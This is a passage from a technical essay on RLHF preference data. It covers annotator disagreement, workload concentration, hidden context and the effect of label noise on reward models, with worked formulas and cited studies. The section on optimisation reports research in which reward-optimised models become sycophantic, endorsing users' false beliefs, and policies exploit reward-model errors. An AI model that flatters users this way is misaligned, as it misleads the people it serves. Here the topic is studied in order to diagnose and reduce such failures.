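Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. Collecting more single labels gives a better estimate of μ and reveals nothing about the other two. At a 50–50 split μ is 0, which fits at least three very different populations:

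| Population | Share choosing A | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Would answer "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random each time (τ = 0, α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B (τ = 1, α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

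An ordinary overlap set can measure only the first two columns of percentages, and they are identical in every row. A developer might want to average out the variation in the first population, offer different models to the second, and drop the comparison for the third.

A lopsided vote is ambiguous too. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A, so that μ is 0.4. It may be that 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or that 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly between A and B. Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination of α and τ is possible as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ², so the ambiguity disappears only when the population is unanimous.

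### What a second answer from the same person adds

Repeat answers make it possible to calculate how large the persistent part of the disagreement is. Start with two different annotators and multiply their coded answers. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the disagreement rate. Because the two people answer independently, the average product is also μ × μ. Setting the two expressions equal gives

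D_between = (1 − μ²) / 2

Now ask one annotator twice. If the two answers are independent apart from that person's lean, their average product is m². Averaged over all annotators this becomes μ² + τ, because a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Therefore

D_within = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

D_between − D_within = τ / 2

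Disagreement between people minus disagreement within a person is therefore half the persistent component, τ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of annotators pick the short answer 90% of the time and the other 30% pick it 10% of the time. Each annotator contradicts their own earlier answer in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of repeats. The short answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of all votes, so two different people disagree 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 44.9% of the time. The gap between these two rates is 26.9 points. The leans are 0.8 and −0.8, with an average of 0.32, so τ is 0.64 − 0.32² = 0.538. The formula gives the gap as half of τ, or 0.269, which matches. About 60% of the disagreement between people therefore comes from lasting differences, and the rest comes from people's inconsistency with themselves.

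The same subtraction works for averages over many comparisons, but the result depends heavily on how often annotators contradict themselves, which developers seldom measure. Annotators who agree 72% of the time disagree 28% of the time. If they also contradicted themselves 25% of the time, as people did in the language tasks of *Consistency is Key*, lasting differences would account for only 3 of those 28 points. If they contradicted themselves 10% of the time, lasting differences would account for 18 points, and published preference data are compatible with either rate.

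The calculation relies on a person's two answers being independent given their lean. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates the persistent component. A habit of clicking the left-hand response would also look like a lasting preference if the responses stayed in the same order, so repeats should reverse the order. A large τ could mean either that people have different values or that they have read the instructions differently, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge.

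Repeat questions can't distinguish a fickle preference from no preference, since both produce inconsistent answers. A "no preference" button can, because the share of annotators who press it estimates α directly. But the button can't show whether annotators disagree because they hold firm, opposing preferences or because their individual preferences change, so a full diagnosis needs both methods. The estimate also assumes that annotators use the button as intended. Habit probably plays a part too, since the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* differed so much in how often they called ties.

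Working out why annotators disagree on a single comparison takes many answers. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data, where each comparison received 512 single labels and up to 64 pairs of repeat answers. Estimating the average over a dataset takes far fewer answers per comparison. With 500 comparisons judged by two people and 500 judged twice by the same person, the gap between the two disagreement rates has a margin of error of roughly ±5 percentage points, assuming the comparisons are independent. The repeats should come from the overlap set, so that both rates are measured on the same material.

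Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat. For a project of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, they put the cost of 500 repeats at $250, or 5% of the budget. They consider 15–20 repeats per person enough to judge individual annotators. That seems optimistic, because with 20 repeats, someone who agrees with their earlier answers 80% of the time could easily score from about 60% to 95%.

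When annotators have not been asked to repeat comparisons but the data record who labelled what, a statistical model can partly explain disagreement from patterns across comparisons. *NUTMEG* (2025) jointly estimates each annotator's competence and whether groups of annotators consistently give different labels. The model treats consistent differences between groups as real, but lowers its estimate of a person's competence when that person's labels differ from the group's in no consistent direction. Someone with stable tastes that match no group's could therefore look incompetent, and only asking that person again would show that their tastes are stable.

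## How does one annotator's taste get into the reward?

An annotator's stable taste influences the reward in proportion to that person's share of the labels. If Tom, who likes longer answers, supplies one label in a thousand, he hardly affects what the reward model learns about length, but he affects it a great deal if he supplies one in five. Collecting more comparisons from the same team won't reduce his influence, because he will label a fifth of the new ones too.

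Having one label per comparison is a different problem from having few annotators, although the two often occur together. If a developer picks a new person at random for every comparison, each label is a noisy but unbiased sample of the pool's taste, so over many similar comparisons the reward approaches the pool's average. Individual tastes bias the reward when a few people supply most of the labels, when annotators judge prompts they wrote or chose themselves, or when particular topics go to particular people.

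### Three sources of error

Consider one thing a reward model has to learn, which is how much annotators like long answers. Take comparisons between a longer and a shorter response, and code each label as 1 if the annotator chose the longer one and 0 otherwise. The label that annotator j gives to comparison i is then

y_ij = μ + a_j + c_i + e_ij

The developer wants to estimate μ, the rate at which the whole pool would choose the longer response. The term a_j is the difference between annotator j's rate and μ. The term c_i reflects the comparison, since the longer response is better in some pairs. The remainder, e_ij, is label error plus any reaction specific to that annotator and comparison.

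Now average M labels on N comparisons, each with the same number of labels, and let w_j be the share of labels that annotator j supplied. The error in the average is

average − μ = Σ_j w_j a_j + (average of c_i) + (average of e_ij)

If the software assigns comparisons at random, the three parts are independent and their variances add:

error variance = σ_a² × Σ_j w_j² + σ_c² / N + σ_e² / M

where σ_a², σ_c² and σ_e² are the variances of a_j, c_i and e_ij. In single-labelled data M equals N. More comparisons shrink the parts due to comparisons and label error, but leave the annotator part unchanged unless they change how the work is divided. If J people do equal amounts of work, Σ w_j² is 1/J. More generally, 1 / Σ w_j² is the effective number of annotators, meaning the number of equally busy people who would produce the same error.

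The annotator part is random only in that the developer might have hired other people. Once the team is hired, this part pushes the reward in the same direction on every prompt, so in practice it acts as a bias.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reach the same structure from learning theory. They bound the gap between a reward model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population of users. With m annotators who label n comparisons each, the main part of the bound is proportional to

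√[(variance within annotators / n + variance between annotators) / m]

As n grows, the bound approaches a constant above zero, but as m grows it falls to zero, even if each annotator labels only one comparison. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a small team must produce a large error, but it levels off as n grows for the same reason that the annotator part discussed above stays constant.

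### Workloads in practice

Preference labelling tends to concentrate among a few people. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. The dataset had 115 annotators in total. If the 20 shared their 80% equally and the other 95 shared the remaining 20% equally, then

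Σ w_j² = 20 × 0.04² + 95 × 0.0021² = 0.032

which gives an effective number of 31. Uneven workloads within either group would make it lower. The estimate is rough because the 80% may describe only one stage of the project.

Suppose that the pool as a whole chooses the longer response half the time, and that annotators' individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a value chosen for illustration. The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for an estimate that uses every comparison in the dataset.

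| Who labels | Comparisons | Effective annotators | Error from annotators' tastes | Error from comparisons and label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people supply 80%, 95 supply the rest | 169,352 | 31 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| The same people, ten times the data | 1,693,520 | 31 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 115 people with equal workloads | 169,352 | 115 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| A different person for every comparison | 169,352 | 169,352 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

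With these workloads, annotators' tastes become the larger source of error after only about 300 comparisons. The last row also has one label per comparison, but its total error is the smallest of any row with the same amount of data. Collecting three labels per comparison from the same 115 people, with the work divided the same way, would not change the 2.7 points.

A reward model learns much more than one average, and the relative importance of label error, the particular pairs and the annotators' tastes can differ for narrow subjects. If the model saw only 50 comparisons about tax law, label error and the particular pairs would matter far more. But if only three people labelled those 50, their tastes would matter more too.

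HH-RLHF is not an extreme case. In OpenAI's *WebGPT* project (2021), on answering questions using a web browser, 5 of 56 contractors provided around half of the data. That data included written demonstrations as well as comparisons, but if the comparisons followed the same pattern, the effective number of annotators was at most 18.

However, a small team makes close communication with full-time workers easier, which is why Ouyang and colleagues kept theirs to about 40 contractors. Coaching can lower σ_a, the standard deviation between annotators, by making their standards more alike. Halving σ_a reduces the error as much as quadrupling the effective number of annotators. But a coached team will agree on the researchers' standard, which may differ from the one an uncoached pool would have applied.

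The formula also uses the pool's average as its target, so if the pool doesn't resemble the users, hiring more people from the same source can't correct that. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, who mostly spoke English, were clearly not representative of the people their models would affect.

Nor does the formula hold if annotators' departures from the average are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that shared working conditions could cause this. A team that spends its mornings on distressing safety material might, for instance, come to reward soothing answers in the afternoon. If the departures of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, then J annotators are worth only

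J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 31 annotators are worth about 8, and no team, however large, is worth more than 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on preference annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to any influence that a team shares, such as an ambiguous instruction.

### When annotators choose what they judge

Random assignment spreads each annotator's taste across all topics. Without it, one annotator can judge most of the comparisons on a topic while supplying only a small share of the whole dataset. Suppose 500 comparisons in a dataset of 169,352 concern medication, and one nurse wrote and judged 300 of them. Within that topic, the sum of the annotators' squared shares is at least 0.6² = 0.36, so the effective number of annotators is below 3. The nurse's share of the whole dataset would be only 0.2%, so a check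 of total workloads would not reveal the problem.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers held their own conversations with the model and judged its replies. For the harmlessness part of the dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, without guidelines on what counted as harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited these conversations in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that people had interpreted the task very differently. Some asked about violent crime or bestiality, while others apparently thought that farts or alphabet soup were harmful enough. The person who chose the topic also decided which reply was worse, so the labels on mild prompts tend to come from people who consider mild things harmful. A reward model trained on these labels cannot separate the topic from the people who chose it.

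Annotators who judge replies to their own prompts may also favour flattery. An annotator whose prompt contains a misconception probably holds that misconception and may prefer the reply that confirms it. A second person would be less likely to share it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore conjecture that data from people who judge their own prompts produce more sycophantic models, which tend to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They haven't tested this, but a developer could test it by giving a sample of those comparisons to other annotators.

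A model may learn to recognise individual annotators by their writing. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets of language exercises written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each. BERT did well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (1 is perfect), but poorly on MNLI, with scores below 0.5.

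They then tested the model on examples written by people whose work was not in its training data. For OpenBookQA, where one person wrote 24% of the examples, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size in all five tests. Each test covered only about 40 to 130 examples, but a drop in all five is unlikely to be chance. For CommonsenseQA, accuracy was lower than on a random split in some tests and higher in others. For MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples divided more evenly among annotators, the results ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

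Geva and colleagues also checked whether some writers' examples were simply harder. When they moved 10–30% of one writer's examples into the training data, accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The model had evidently lacked information about the writer.

These annotators wrote the text that the model had to classify, whereas a preference annotator often only chooses between two responses, so the finding applies best to data in which the annotator also wrote the prompt. If Tom's phrasing is recognisable, a reward model can learn to favour long answers after prompts that read like his. Its accuracy on Tom's other comparisons will look good, and users who write like Tom will get the answers Tom likes. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on people who contributed nothing to the training set, which would reveal that the model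 had learned Tom's taste.

### Tests on reward models

Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test on InstructGPT's reward model. They split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices of annotators they had trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) of the choices of the group left out. Guessing would get 50% right, so the models kept seven-eighths of their advantage over chance (19.6 of 22.4 points) with new annotators.

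The 2.8-point drop is probably a real but modest effect of individual taste. However, the held-out annotators had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions as everyone else, so holding them out can only detect tastes that differ within the team, not those the whole team shares. The models had also trained on labels from about 32 people, enough to dilute any one person's habits. A reward model trained on labels from five people would probably lose more.

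Ouyang and colleagues also report that their second, unscreened group of annotators, from the same vendors, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This is weaker evidence because the original team preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree when one model is that much better.

Jha compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. On 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

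The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowdworkers did not differ. If all four annotators came from one pool in which any two people agree 70% of the time, every comparison were equally hard, and nobody called a tie, both pairs would be unanimous with probability 0.7² = 0.49. They would be unanimous for opposite responses with probability 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, which is 9.2% of the unanimous cases. MultiPref does allow ties, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that ordinary disagreement can account for reversals on this scale. A fairer test would pair each expert with a crowdworker and compare the two mixed pairs. If they reverse each other just as often, the type of annotator makes no difference.

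Despite the reversals, experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six AI models in the same order, though this may not hold for other sets of models. Switching from one group to the other changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and two models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that at least one of six models would change places 28% of the time, and that with ten models spread over the same range the figure would be 86%. The changes in win rate are also the better evidence that the groups differ, because their standard deviation was 1.9 points, while random changes to the labels would move each model by roughly 1 point. Jha did not train reward models on the two sets of labels, so the effect on the reward remains a conjecture.

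However, evidence from Bai and colleagues suggests that a reward model can average out some of the annotators' individual tastes. On about 320 test comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from crowdworkers. The model may equally have averaged out the crowdworkers' mistakes, which would also raise agreement. With so few comparisons, the slight difference could also be due to chance.

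However, averaging does not remove habits that the crowdworkers shared. Bai and colleagues observed that the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, presumably because few of them clicked on the links.

Using more annotators can also cause problems when all their labels go into one reward model. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested this on simulated control tasks by spreading the same number of preference pairs over pools of 10 to 100 annotators. Conventional reward models did worse as the pool grew, while a design that routes conflicting preferences to different parts of the network held steady. The two were about equal with 10 annotators, whose preferences were fairly similar. In early experiments with language models, Liu and colleagues report that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial cues such as text format, though they give no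 figures.

These results are compatible with the formula because the control tasks measure success at a fixed goal, and ten like-minded people can teach a fixed goal more efficiently than a hundred who disagree about it. If the developer instead wants the average taste of a large population, ten people may give clear and consistent labels that don't match it.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

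Even with unlimited annotators and random assignment, pooled choices can misrepresent people, because a choice doesn't record how much it matters to the person making it. Suppose 60% of users would gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% would gain 5 units from getting B instead of A. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But users would be better off with B, by an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

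In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects the annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less, which benefits most users a little but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

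Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other available responses. The proof covers any hidden context, including a mix of labels that annotators produced under different instructions.

Less information is lost if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from A, the other 40% gain 5 units from B, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with benefit as the score. The first group then chooses A only 73% of the time, while the second nearly always chooses B. A wins just 44% of comparisons, so the reward correctly favours B. The first group's inconsistency looks like label error, but it carries information about how strongly people feel. This doesn't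 always correct the reward. If the benefits are 2 and 6 units instead, A wins 53% of comparisons although B is still better on average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They then divide the highest average benefit that any policy could deliver by the average benefit that the trained policy does deliver. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and a constant k sets how strongly they determine people's choices. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which this ratio is at least

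(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited users. At k = 5, where someone with the largest possible difference in benefit chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time, the ratio is about 2.5. Standard RLHF can do much worse, with a ratio that may grow exponentially in k once the policy has to stay close to the original model. All of these are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed mathematically, and they don't show how much benefit a typical model loses.

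Adding annotators can reduce idiosyncratic bias, but hidden context needs a different remedy. More annotators bring the reward closer to the pool's average choices, even when those choices are a poor guide to what would benefit people most.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

As the opening section explained, optimisation can multiply the odds of one response over another by e^(margin/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. In the example of length, the pool is evenly split, but a team of 31 effective annotators with an error of 2.7 points chooses the longer response 52.7% of the time. If the two responses are otherwise equally good, the reward margin is log(0.527/0.473) = 0.108. At a β of 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e^2.16 = 8.7, so a model that originally gave the longer answer half the time would now give it 90% of the time.

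Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and other differences between responses compete with length. Shapira and colleagues give a formula that takes those differences into account. Let p be the share of the original model's responses that have some feature, such as agreeing with the user. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the feature, m₀ the average over responses without it, and Z the average over all responses. Optimisation then changes the feature's frequency by

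p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the example, p is 0.5 and m₁ is 8.7 times m₀, so the change is 0.40, which takes the frequency from 50% to 90% as before. If the original model almost never produces the feature, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a small bias has little effect. If responses with the feature tend to be worse in other ways that lower their reward, m₁ can be lower than m₀, and optimisation makes the feature rarer despite the bias. Under weak optimisation, only the average rewards of the two groups matter, but under strong optimisation a few responses with exceptionally high rewards can dominate the average, so the direction of the change may reverse as training continues.

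To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the final choice more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and more accurate on the rest.

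This is good evidence that optimisation enlarges whatever bias the reward contains, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. The annotators may have preferred answers that expressed agreement, or the reward models may have been unable to distinguish true answers from false ones.

Bai and colleagues measured a related effect. They split their dataset into two random halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimised a policy against one model while using the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher scores. By then the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model's half of the data.

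However, the same annotators labelled both halves. If a crowdworker who labelled many of the comparisons strongly preferred bullet points, both reward models would have learned to reward them, and both scores would have kept rising as the policy produced more. The test detects errors caused by mislabelling and by the choice of comparisons, but almost none of those caused by the tastes of the people who did most of the labelling. Splitting the data by annotator, so that no one contributed to both halves, would let the second reward model reveal those errors too.

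## How much does label error harm a reward model?

At the error rates that published agreement figures imply, random labelling mistakes usually lower a reward model's accuracy by a few points and make its reward margins much smaller. The damage grows quickly as the share of wrong labels nears half. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as consistently picking the longer response, can do much more harm at the same error rate.

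### Random mistakes shrink the reward margin

Suppose that a share q of annotators would choose response A over response B if nobody made a mistake, and that random mistakes then flip a share e of the labels. A recorded choice of A is either an intended A that stayed the same or an intended B that flipped, so the recorded share is

q′ = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = (1 − 2e)q + e

If annotators err independently, 70% agreement implies an error rate e of about 0.18. A preference that 95% of annotators share then appears in the data as 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.18 = 78.8%. A reward model that fits the recorded shares gives the pair a margin of log(0.788/0.212) = 1.31, compared with log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 if there were no errors.

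| Share who prefer A | Margin without mistakes | Recorded share, 18% flipped | Margin | Recorded share, 30% flipped | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56.4% | 0.26 | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 62.0% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 78.8% | 1.31 | 68.0% | 0.75 |

A stays ahead of B as long as e is below 50%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. In RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the margin's size matters too, because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β, the penalty's weight. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy changes less than it should.

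Lowering β can only partly compensate for this, because label errors shrink the margins of strong preferences by a larger fraction than those of weak ones. In the table, an 18% error rate reduces the margin of the 60% preference to 64% of its original value and that of the 95% preference to 45%. At that error rate, no margin can exceed log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, even if every careful annotator would reject the same dangerous answer.

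Mistakes also make each label less informative. For pairs that are close to evenly split, matching the precision of error-free labels takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, where e is the error rate. That is 2.4 times as many at 18% errors, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset can therefore make up for a good deal of random error, unless the error rate is close to 50%.

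### Mistakes with a pattern can reverse the order

Suppose that in 18% of comparisons annotators pick the longer response without reading. If 60% of careful annotators prefer the shorter one, it wins only 0.82 × 0.6 = 49.2% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score the longer one higher, even though only 11% of the labels on that pair are wrong. The same reversal happens whenever the majority of careful annotators preferring the shorter response is below about 61%, and collecting more data makes the model more confident in the wrong order.

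Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and patterned label errors on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy instead of training a separate reward model. In some runs they flipped labels at random, and in others they flipped labels to favour shorter responses.

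| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels based on length reduced accuracy almost to chance, while flipping the same number at random reduced it by one point. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the share of flipped labels rose, so differences of a point or two probably mean little, but length-based flips did more harm than random ones at every rate.

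A pattern in label errors can do this kind of damage only if it is linked to the content of the responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of graded labels, found that systematic shifts in the labels had little effect on accuracy. Reward models trained on the shifted labels scored between 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This is probably because the shifts did not favour any feature, such as length, that the model could learn to reward.

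### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

The most controlled test comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and used those scores to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. They then introduced errors into 5% to 50% of the labels and trained a smaller model on the resulting data with DPO. Finally, they measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the same model before training.

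Below a 30% error rate, each further 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it fell by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, and the model ended up worse than it started only at 50%. This matches the formula, which predicts that the harm rises steeply as the error rate nears 50%.

Gao and colleagues also compared errors spread evenly across pairs with errors concentrated on pairs with similar scores, where people are most likely to make mistakes. At the same overall error rate, the distribution made no significant difference.

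Their labels were perfect before they added errors, but human labels already contain some. If a share e₀ of labels is already wrong and a researcher flips a further share s at random, the signal shrinks to (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2s) of its error-free strength. About a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong if its 63% agreement reflects only independent mistakes. Flipping 30% of them then leaves a signal of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as if 40% of the labels were wrong.

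This helps to explain the results in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, which flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four language models as reward models on each. The models kept 93–95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and 79–93% on HH-RLHF. The paper describes reward models as largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which is too generous because a model that guesses also keeps a large share of its accuracy. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean 63%, which loses about a third of the advantage over guessing (50%). Keeping 79% would mean 55%, which loses about three-quarters.

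The same experiments confirm that random flips push predicted probabilities towards 50%. This improved calibration, because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. For the smaller one, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The average margin shrank much faster. It halved at 16% flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. (The formula puts this point at 25% for nearly even preferences, and earlier for strong ones.)

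A smaller margin alone does not change which response the model prefers, though Wu treats it as damage that accuracy tests fail to detect. Two other measurements are more worrying. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its preferred response on 11% of test pairs, though some of those changes would happen between any two training runs. The correlation between a response's length and its reward also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random flips do not favour long responses, so the model must have become worse at recognising subtler qualities and relied more on length.

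Accuracy can also understate the effect of label error on the policy. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of UltraFeedback's labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SimPO, a method related to DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the flips lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 32.1% to 25.1%. The win rate was 17.1% before preference training, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain.

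Wu tested the effect on a simpler policy, which generates up to 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The more labels Wu flipped, the less this selection improved the answers, as judged by the reward model trained on unflipped labels. With 50% of labels flipped, selection was no better than picking at random. The corrupted reward models still gave the selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Taking the maximum over more candidates raises the score regardless of label quality, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were sound.

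| Experiment | Random corruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, HH-RLHF, smaller model | 10% flipped | accuracy down 0.9 points |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences*, HelpSteer2 | 25% replaced at random | accuracy 84.3% → 80.4% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences*, HelpSteer2 | 50% replaced at random | accuracy 84.3% → 75.7% |
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, four datasets | 30% flipped | 79–95% of best accuracy kept |
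| Cho and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 20% flipped | policy's win rate 32.1% → 25.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, simulated labels | from 40% to 50% wrong | policy's win rate down 20–30 points |

A label replaced at random is still right about half the time, so the two HelpSteer2 rows correspond to roughly 12.5% and 25% of labels flipped. The four-point loss at the lower rate is larger than Wu's 0.9-point loss at 10%. HelpSteer2 is far smaller than HH-RLHF, so it has fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The model also trained on the data for five passes, which gave it more chances to memorise mistakes.

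Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but Wu flipped every close pair, which teaches the model a consistent false rule about small differences. Careless or undecided annotators would get about half of those pairs wrong, which adds noise instead.

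### Does removing doubtful comparisons help?

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the comparisons most likely to be mislabelled from OpenAI's summary data, and found that this generally lowered the reward model's accuracy. For each annotator, they worked out how confident the person had to be for their labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training the reward model than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with others did not help either.

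Filters based on a reward model's own scores have done better. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) for every pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

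The team then split the data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the remaining tenths did well, although the tenth with the largest margins did not produce the best one. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made that data useful for training. Reward models trained with such corrections also made the later PPO stage more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly less harmful and, by a smaller margin, more helpful.

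*RLTHF* (2025) repeated the flipping on two datasets, reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of OpenAI's summary labels that a reward model contradicted. In both cases, the policy trained on the flipped labels improved more. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise found that a reward model trained on a subset of reliable-looking pairs produced better policies than one trained on all of them.

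These studies show that some labels conflict with the rest of the data, but not that annotators made mistakes. If 18% of annotators always prefer long answers, as in the example of Maria and Tom, a reward model will learn the majority's taste, and its predictions will conflict with the labels of people like Tom. Flipping those labels removes a real minority preference. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. This doesn't rule out a real minority preference, because GPT-4 may share the majority's taste.

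Detecting flipped labels is also imprecise. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random and used a training method that gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily disturbed. By the end of training, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of the data were flipped. A developer who discarded that fifth would lose seven correct labels for every three wrong ones, though the method was not designed as a filter. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) keeps all the pairs and uses features such as the margin to estimate the probability that each label is reversed.

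Whether filtering helps depends on where the label errors are. Gao and colleagues removed the pairs whose two responses had similar true scores. When errors were spread evenly, the filter neither lowered the error rate nor improved the policy. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, a moderate filter helped consistently, even though it discarded more than half of the data. A very strict filter hurt in every case because too little data remained. The team chose which pairs to remove using the true scores, which developers don't have, so these results are a best case for filtering.

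### Filtering by agreement

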